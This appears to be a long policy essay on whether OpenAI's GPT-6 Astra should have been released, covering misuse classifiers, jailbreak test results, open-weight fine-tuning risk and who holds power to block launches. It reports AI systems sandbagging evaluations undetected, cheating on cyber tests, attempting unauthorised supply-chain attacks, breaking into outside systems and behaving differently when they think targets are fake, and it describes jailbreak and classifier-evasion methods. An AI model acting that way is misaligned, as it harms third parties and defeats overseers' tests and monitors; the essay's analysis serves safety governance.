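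On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its system card to warn that a lack of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The correction was right, but readers needed it most before the release, when the model's good behaviour was a central argument for going ahead.

The comparison with Sol also leaves out how much harm each mistake could do. Suppose Astra oversteps half as often as Sol but does three times as much damage each time because it is better at hacking. The expected damage would then be 1.5 times as high (0.5 × 3), even though Astra is better behaved. Nobody has measured the real ratio. OpenAI's figures show that Astra is an improvement, but they can't show on their own that it is safe enough.

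### Was a month long enough?

Critical is OpenAI's highest rating, so if it leads only to a partial pause of less than four weeks, critics can reasonably ask what finding would ever lead to a refusal. The launch came just two days after the rating was confirmed. On September 1, OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on its own safeguards. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, presented the launch as a company warning about its model and then releasing it anyway. Forlini mentions unnamed people who considered the new monitoring insufficient.

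OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hurry, because Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week. There is no evidence that competition determined the release date.

In OpenAI's defence, the work began before August 7. The company had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and it had been securing its training systems since July. A longer wait would have protected the public mainly from a version that completes 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks, and defenders would have gone without a tool that finds flaws before criminals do. Brockman told reporters that at this level of capability "safety has to become our top priority", according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*.

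This defence works fairly well for misuse, because OpenAI kept the most dangerous functions away from most customers. It is weaker for harm that the model causes by itself, because vetting customers doesn't help much if Astra oversteps while doing an ordinary task for an honest one. The evidence on that kind of harm was also the least complete at launch. AISI was already investigating whether Astra attacks outside systems only when it believes they are fake. Waiting for the answer would have been a more specific and better reason for a longer delay than the general feeling that a top rating deserves more than a month.

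OpenAI's finding about Astra was more serious than Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4 and led to a pause and much tighter access, but both companies released their models. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower of two weapons thresholds, while OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the higher of its two cyber thresholds. Anthropic had prepared its protections months ahead and disclosed no delay. After the first warning, OpenAI held Astra back while it strengthened some of its protections. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the general public with fairly narrow classifiers, whereas OpenAI reserved Astra's most dangerous functions for vetted users.

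## Do the added safeguards reduce the risk enough to justify release?

Safeguards can reasonably replace blocking a release when the danger comes from malicious users who need a lot of help from a model running on the company's own servers. They are a weaker substitute when one successful misuse is enough to cause the harm, or when the model itself causes it. Most safeguards stop working once a company publishes a model's weights.

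### The case for release with safeguards

Dangerous uses are a small share of all uses. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a new classifier for weapons-related requests in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, whereas withholding the model would have blocked all of them. The classifier would therefore rarely affect ordinary users, but the danger could still be large, because even one conversation in many millions could lead to serious harm.

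Good and bad uses are harder to separate in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) states that no system can fully prevent misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

A company that hosts its model can also restrict access after launch. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists ways to do this if the risk rises: block more requests, cut quotas, make users prove their identity again, move them to a lower tier of access, or shut them out. These measures can't take back an answer or a working exploit that a user has already saved.

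The same document argues that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, so the best protection is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. It criticises limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners", as Anthropic was doing that month with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make this criticism, and five months later it too initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The document acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run such models themselves, and OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies. Defenders who are already well protected will therefore probably benefit first.

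The defenders' head start is short. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, calls it an adaptation buffer, meaning the delay that strong safeguards on the leading models create before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the more recent gap holds, downloadable models will match Astra at hacking between about January and April 2027. This is probably the best argument for releasing with safeguards, because cancelling Astra would not have stopped those models from arriving, and defenders would have had less time to prepare with a comparable tool.

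Limited release also reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. After launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic planned to run slower, more accurate monitors over past conversations and to pay specialists to watch black markets for jailbreaks. It aimed to respond to each jailbreak within days or weeks by having a language model write many variations of it and training the classifier on those. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of the system, an error in the software surrounding the classifier let them receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

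### How a misuse classifier works

Anthropic's version is called a Constitutional Classifier, because a written list of rules, the constitution, determines what it blocks. The company builds and uses it in five steps:

1. Staff write the rules in plain language, covering both forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
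2. A model without safeguards writes example requests and answers for each topic.
3. Software translates and rephrases the examples and disguises some as jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
4. Engineers train a language model on these examples, together with a large pool of harmless text, to tell the two kinds apart.
5. In use, one classifier reads the user's request. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, token by token, whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the answer stops.

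Lowering that level catches more attacks but blocks more students and researchers. The permitted topics in the first step also matter, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry will tend to block chemistry in general.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

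### How well classifiers perform

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attempt got six answered in detail similar to the unprotected model's.

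The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a lighter version. In automated tests, this version helped the model refuse over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

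A 95% block rate is also less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attacks works. Someone planning a weapon needs many answers, though, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account. That is why companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which let an attacker find one method that works and then use it to ask anything.

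In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, found weaknesses in the earlier design and tested three replacements. They counted a high-risk flaw when an attack got the protected model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Real queries refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
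|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Newest design | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest design is cheaper to run because it reuses computation the main model has already done. A simple detector, called a linear probe, monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes, with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking this system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got all eight questions answered in even half the detail.

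The improvement in cost is much clearer than the improvement in strength. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.7 high-risk flaws on average, so finding only one could easily be chance. The lower cost still helps safety, because a company is more likely to check every conversation if doing so is cheap.

The paid testers also weren't the strongest possible attackers. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, with substantial effort and automated tools. But evading the classifiers often makes the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, two evasion methods cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Because the loss differed between methods, a better one might reduce accuracy less.

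The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether Astra refused harmful requests and allowed harmless ones. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. On this test, Astra wrongly refused almost five times as many harmless requests as GPT-5.6 Sol and still answered about one in six harmful ones, though such answers can vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

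### What government testers found

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

Safeguards vary a lot in strength between companies and topics. Simple, widely known methods got past those on some recent models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team said it took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and AISI reports that the same model's safeguards on other topics took much less time to break. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.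 The effort a company put into its defences mattered most.

More recent results show that even the best defences can still be broken. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's team got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate this work, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak will become a less useful measure of safety.

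Whether seven hours is enough depends on who is attacking. It is a serious obstacle for an amateur working alone, the kind of attacker Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers, but only a day's work for a government or a well-funded criminal group. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include well-resourced attackers, so its task in designing cyber safeguards is much harder than Anthropic's was with Opus 4.

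AISI's work also supports the companies in one respect, because its tests are meant to help developers fix vulnerabilities. Its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of them, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

### Who decides that the safeguards work?

The company that wants to launch also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. For Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that its measures met its own standard. OpenAI's leaders approved Astra's safeguards based on an internal report, and outsiders can read only a summary. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to withhold the full report, which contains details that could help attackers, but outsiders therefore can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

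Outside testers only partly solve this problem, because they look for failures while the company decides which failures count. For example, Anthropic doesn't count an attack that gets five of the company's eight questions answered as a high-risk flaw, though that threshold may be sensible. In the company's favour, its researchers published the 13 flaws in the earlier design and the jailbreaks that experts found outside the reward programme.

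### When the tests themselves mislead

A company chooses safeguards based on its test results, so misleading results can lead it to choose the wrong ones. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to, could deliberately do badly on a test without the company's monitors noticing. A model that did this unprompted could be rated less dangerous than it is and given weaker safeguards. OpenAI hasn't reported Astra doing this unprompted. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams have publicly said they are deeply concerned about how much harder Astra is to monitor than its predecessor.

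Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Inflated scores would at least make a company more cautious, but they are a poor guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

These problems affect the case for release more than the case for refusal. A developer can withhold a model because it is unsure about the test results, but to release the model, it has to trust those results enough to say that particular safeguards are sufficient.

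### Harm without a malicious user

Misuse classifiers and user vetting do little against harm that a model causes by itself. AISI reported that during a routine cybersecurity test it ran in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and a government safety institute is among the most trustworthy users it could choose.

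OpenAI relies mainly on the model's good behaviour to prevent this kind of harm, and hopes that future models will never trigger its monitors. Its pre-launch tests suggested that Astra was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. But on September 28, almost four weeks after the launch, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

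Both findings can be correct, since the two organisations used different scenarios and a more skilled model may attempt attacks that a weaker one wouldn't. But OpenAI's argument for release depended heavily on Astra being better behaved than its predecessor, and AISI's result greatly weakens that claim.

If OpenAI had refused to launch Astra, this risk would have remained, because its staff would have kept using the model. But Astra could have acted in far fewer places, and its users would have known what to watch for.

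### A release that OpenAI could not undo

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and run. Most of the safeguards described so far don't work on such models. Anyone running them can switch off any classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals, and OpenAI can't fix a weakness in copies it doesn't control. In July, Sam Altman had postponed the release for extra safety tests, and the models came out about three weeks late.

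OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained the larger of the two models in three ways:

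- They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable.
- They trained it on biology questions, including ones about finding errors in laboratory procedures, and taught it to search the web more effectively.
- They trained it on 264 hacking puzzles in a setting where it could run commands and use security software.

The retrained model improved substantially at biology. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its High threshold. In separate SecureBio tests with web browsing, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

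The model barely improved at hacking. It failed every exercise in a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. It failed mostly because of general problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, which more hacking practice didn't fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI decided to release the model, and the researchers write that their results contributed to that decision.

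This was a better test than asking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because a serious attacker wouldn't use the released version. The comparison with other open models was also stricter on gpt-oss, since the researchers didn't retrain the others. But they say they may have underestimated the worst case because their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker in 2027 will also have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025, and the weights will still be available.

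Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with other open models. Suppose each new open model is 3% more dangerous than the best existing one. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 24 releases the danger has doubled (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03). They therefore argue that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

Researchers are looking for safeguards that remain after a model's weights are released, and the most promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. In October 2026, AISI found that such filtering worked well in open models that analyse proteins, though further training might undo it.

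### When safeguards can replace a refusal

Safeguards work best when causing harm takes many successful steps, and both companies' biology safeguards depend on this. Anthropic's experts said an amateur would need repeated help over a long period to build a biological weapon, and OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting through for the same reason. An imperfect classifier can still ruin such a project if it blocks some of the steps and alerts the company to the rest. A cyberattack, however, may need only one success. Astra took 29 hours to build a working browser attack, and an attacker who got that far undetected could use it against many targets without returning to the model.

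The company also has to be able to notice a failure and respond before it leads to serious harm. To do that, it must host the model, monitor conversations and be willing to shut off access that customers pay for. It can reasonably expect to respond in time when the risk is a biological weapon, because turning instructions into a weapon takes time. It has much less reason to expect this when a model can delete files or attack a network in minutes, especially if the monitor runs alongside the model and can't stop an action before it happens.

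The more capable the likely attacker, the stronger the evidence for the safeguards should be. If paid testers in a reward programme fail to break them in 1,700 hours, that is fairly good evidence that they would stop amateurs. For a model that could help a government or a large criminal group, a company needs testers with comparable skill and time, and it should let someone with no stake in the launch judge their results. If it can't arrange this, restricting the model to a small group of vetted users is more defensible than trusting a classifier to protect a public launch.

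If a model could cause serious harm by itself, the company should release it only with good evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, or with limits on what it can do without a person's approval. OpenAI had only part of that evidence for Astra.

Developers have to get the decision to release open weights right the first time. The sound approach is the one OpenAI took with gpt-oss, which was to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could and publish it only if the result was acceptable. The same test would rule out publishing Astra's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards that stop most users from getting the model's Critical cyber abilities.

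## Who has the power to refuse a launch?

Safety staff at the large AI companies can advise against a launch, but executives can usually go ahead anyway. Among six leading developers, the only reviewing body that appears to hold a veto is a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, and so far it has used it only to delay launches. Governments rarely get to approve a model before release, though some can force one off the market afterwards.

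A reviewer's "no" can carry three different amounts of weight:

- Advice, where executives may launch over the objection.
- A required signature, where the company's own rules forbid the launch until a particular person approves it. The refusal holds for as long as that person keeps the job and the rules stay the same.
- A veto, where executives can't lift the refusal, because they can neither replace the person who made it nor change the rules.

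Advice still has some influence because OpenAI records what its advisers decided and why. An executive who overrules a written objection will have trouble explaining that choice after an accident.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on every launch, including how much residual risk to accept. Leadership can decide without the group taking part, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and leadership can reappoint them, so a chair who opposed too many launches might not get a second year.

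The board's Safety and Security Committee has much more power, which it gained in stages. When the board created it in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of its four leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it and the full board authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

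The biggest change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, lists the important ones. The nonprofit can halt a model's release, and the corporation's directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety decisions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so on paper it can stop a launch that Altman wants.

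For a long time, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever used this power. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he declined to say whether it had. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a later audit by the same critics, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

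He didn't give the models, the dates or the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the two formal requests led to delays that OpenAI has announced or to ones it kept quiet. If either delay stayed private, the published record understates how often reviews hold up a launch. His testimony shows that the committee does more than it discloses publicly. Still, both requests led only to delays, and the committee met no pushback, so it hasn't yet had to find out whether it would prevail if OpenAI resisted.

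There are several reasons to doubt that it would. Kolter spoke of *requesting* delays, while the agreements with the attorneys general let the committee *require* them. The contract that sets out the committee's approval right is not public, so outsiders can't tell which decisions it covers. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. All of them except Kolter sit on the corporation's board, alongside Altman. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director by late October 2026 who would serve only the nonprofit, but it had not named one when the audit appeared in September. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

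The committee also depends on the company to tell it about problems in time to act on them. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The auditors could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power and dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dispute wasn't about a particular launch, but it showed that a board can be unable to enforce a decision it clearly has the legal right to make.

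### Anthropic's two signatures

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a launch. The Frontier Red Team and internal critics advise them first, as they did for Claude Opus 4. The Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 lists approving training and deployment decisions among the officer's duties. If the officer refused, Amodei could launch only by breaking the policy or getting the board to change it.

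Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. As a co-founder, he is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, and he understands the models better than almost anyone. But he also helps run the company whose launches he approves, owns a large stake in it, and is checking the decisions of a fellow founder.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a less direct role. Under the 2025 policy, if the two officers decided to deploy a model after a full assessment, they had to share the decision and the evidence with both bodies before going ahead, but they didn't need either body's agreement. The board could presumably still have intervened, since, like most boards, it can overrule or replace the chief executive.

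Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. According to the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board, while a holding company of the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees don't approve launches. If they thought the company was reckless, they could elect different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. This gives them real power over the company's direction, which public shareholders can't easily take away, but the process is far too slow to stop a particular model when a new one arrives every two or three months.

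Anthropic therefore has a stronger check than OpenAI inside management but a weaker one outside it. Anthropic's safety officer has to agree to a launch, whereas OpenAI's management can ignore its advisers. But Anthropic has not described an independent committee with the right to delay any release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies publish less about who decides, and their 2025 policies may have changed since. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, an "appropriate corporate governance body" decided whether to accept a safety case. The framework listed several internal councils as examples, including one co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer. Under Microsoft's framework, from the same month, the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation and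 make the final decision.

At Meta, product and research teams review the remaining risk, with a wider group of reviewers when needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the board can't realistically overrule him. In its August 2025 policy, Elon Musk's AI company xAI says it intends to name a "risk owner" for dangers such as cyberattacks, but doesn't say who approves a launch.

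| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Safety team's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Advice |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team and internal critics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Advice; the officer has a required signature |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal council | Google's leadership | Advice |
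| Meta | Product, research and review teams | A leadership team | Zuckerberg | Advice |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Chief executive and board | Advice |
| xAI | Not published | Not published | Musk | None stated |

Management picks the reviewers at all of these companies. A launch may require approval from some of the deciding councils and executives, but they are part of the management that wants the product.

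### Two reviews that went wrong

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that he had heard inside OpenAI that Microsoft never got the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

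Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later said that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them later. The board discovered the launch only after it had happened, although its approval was required. On Kokotajlo's account, the board had the formal power to refuse a launch but acted as if it could only advise.

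OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o on time in the spring of 2024, but under heavy pressure. According to the Washington Post, the company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the safety team squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the paper that the company was rethinking how it did this testing.

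The tests put GPT-4o below the level at which OpenAI's policy would have blocked it, and no later evidence suggests that a longer review would have found a catastrophic danger. But OpenAI set the launch date before it had the results. A safety team in that position can still object, though it has only a week's worth of evidence and the launch party is already planned.

OpenAI has changed its rules since both cases. The board committee got its power to delay releases four months after GPT-4o, and the 2025 Preparedness Framework relies on automated tests that staff can run quickly on every model, with slower expert studies when the advisers ask for them. These changes would probably prevent a repeat of the party invitations more easily than a repeat of Bing, because the committee's authority covers OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which don't include Microsoft.

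Faster tests also made shorter reviews easier to defend. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

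### Pressure on the people who decide

Rivals' release dates are the most visible pressure to launch on schedule. OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, which may explain why the date was so hard to move. A safety team can usually describe the danger of launching only as a probability, while everyone can see what the company would lose by missing the date.

The sums involved have grown enormously. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is a responsible reason to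 wait but also an admission that public shareholders could make such decisions harder.

OpenAI's directors have some legal protection from financial pressure because they must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide about safety. The rule doesn't remove that pressure from the executives who prepare the decision, or from staff whose wealth depends on the company's shares.

Reviewers also work for the people they review. Executives set their budgets, decide their promotions and can reorganise their teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

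In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three told the Associated Press that they dispute this account, and they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

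Advice alone can still delay a launch. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that only days earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had raised. Executives have reason to listen because good safety researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival, and because a leaked objection can do serious damage after a summer of security incidents. But executives can weigh these reasons against others, whereas someone with a veto can stop a launch without persuading them.

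### What can a public authority stop?

The European Union has the broadest formal power. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

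The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get the European Commission's approval before a launch. Its code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed that chapter in 2025, and Meta refused. The company therefore still decides whether to launch. The Commission can reverse that decision later, but doing so would achieve little once a model's weights were public.

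California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's effect therefore depends on what each company chooses to put in its framework. The law doesn't create a licence or give any official the power to delay a release.

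OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the European code, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced it enough. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The document covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain points out that this legally enforceable document leaves out some of the Preparedness Framework's stronger promises, including the one to halt development of a model with Critical abilities.

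The law's first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that it had complied and that its policy was ambiguously worded. According to Fortune (2026), the group replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Any penalty or official finding of a violation would come after the model's release. The penalty could run into the millions of dollars, which would be a minor expense for OpenAI, and the finding would probably hurt more.

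The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses the department's testing centre, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the government's testers offer advice, as most of the companies' own testers do.

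A June order from President Trump called for a framework for voluntary federal reviews by August 1, and Semafor reported that officials finished it on schedule. Forlini (2026) found in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Only selected companies know the details, so outsiders can't tell what would count as failing a review.

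In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. If every signatory set up such a committee, the others would have something closer to OpenAI's. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

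These voluntary arrangements can still have a lot of force. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, and OpenAI agreed to a limited preview. Two weeks earlier, the export-control order had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No reviewer inside a company is publicly known to have done anything so drastic to a frontier model. The government used a trade law about foreign nationals, without a published safety test or a standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Federal officials could stop a model, but they had no settled rules for doing so on safety grounds.

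### What Amodei's proposals would add

Amodei has asked Congress to create such rules, even though they would bind his own company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to airliners, which can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified them. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

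This would be a full veto, because no executive could lift it or replace the person who used it. It would also come before the launch, unlike the European power to withdraw a model. Axios noted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

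That suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. The computing threshold partly addresses it by exempting developers of smaller models. Two other objections are harder to answer. Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, as Amodei concedes, and a government that can block models might use that power to punish companies it dislikes. He proposes limiting the power to the four risks and adding protections against political favouritism, which the events of June have made as important as the power itself.

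In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under this plan, the government could block risky training as well as releases, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan would cover the period when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which a veto over launches alone would not have covered.

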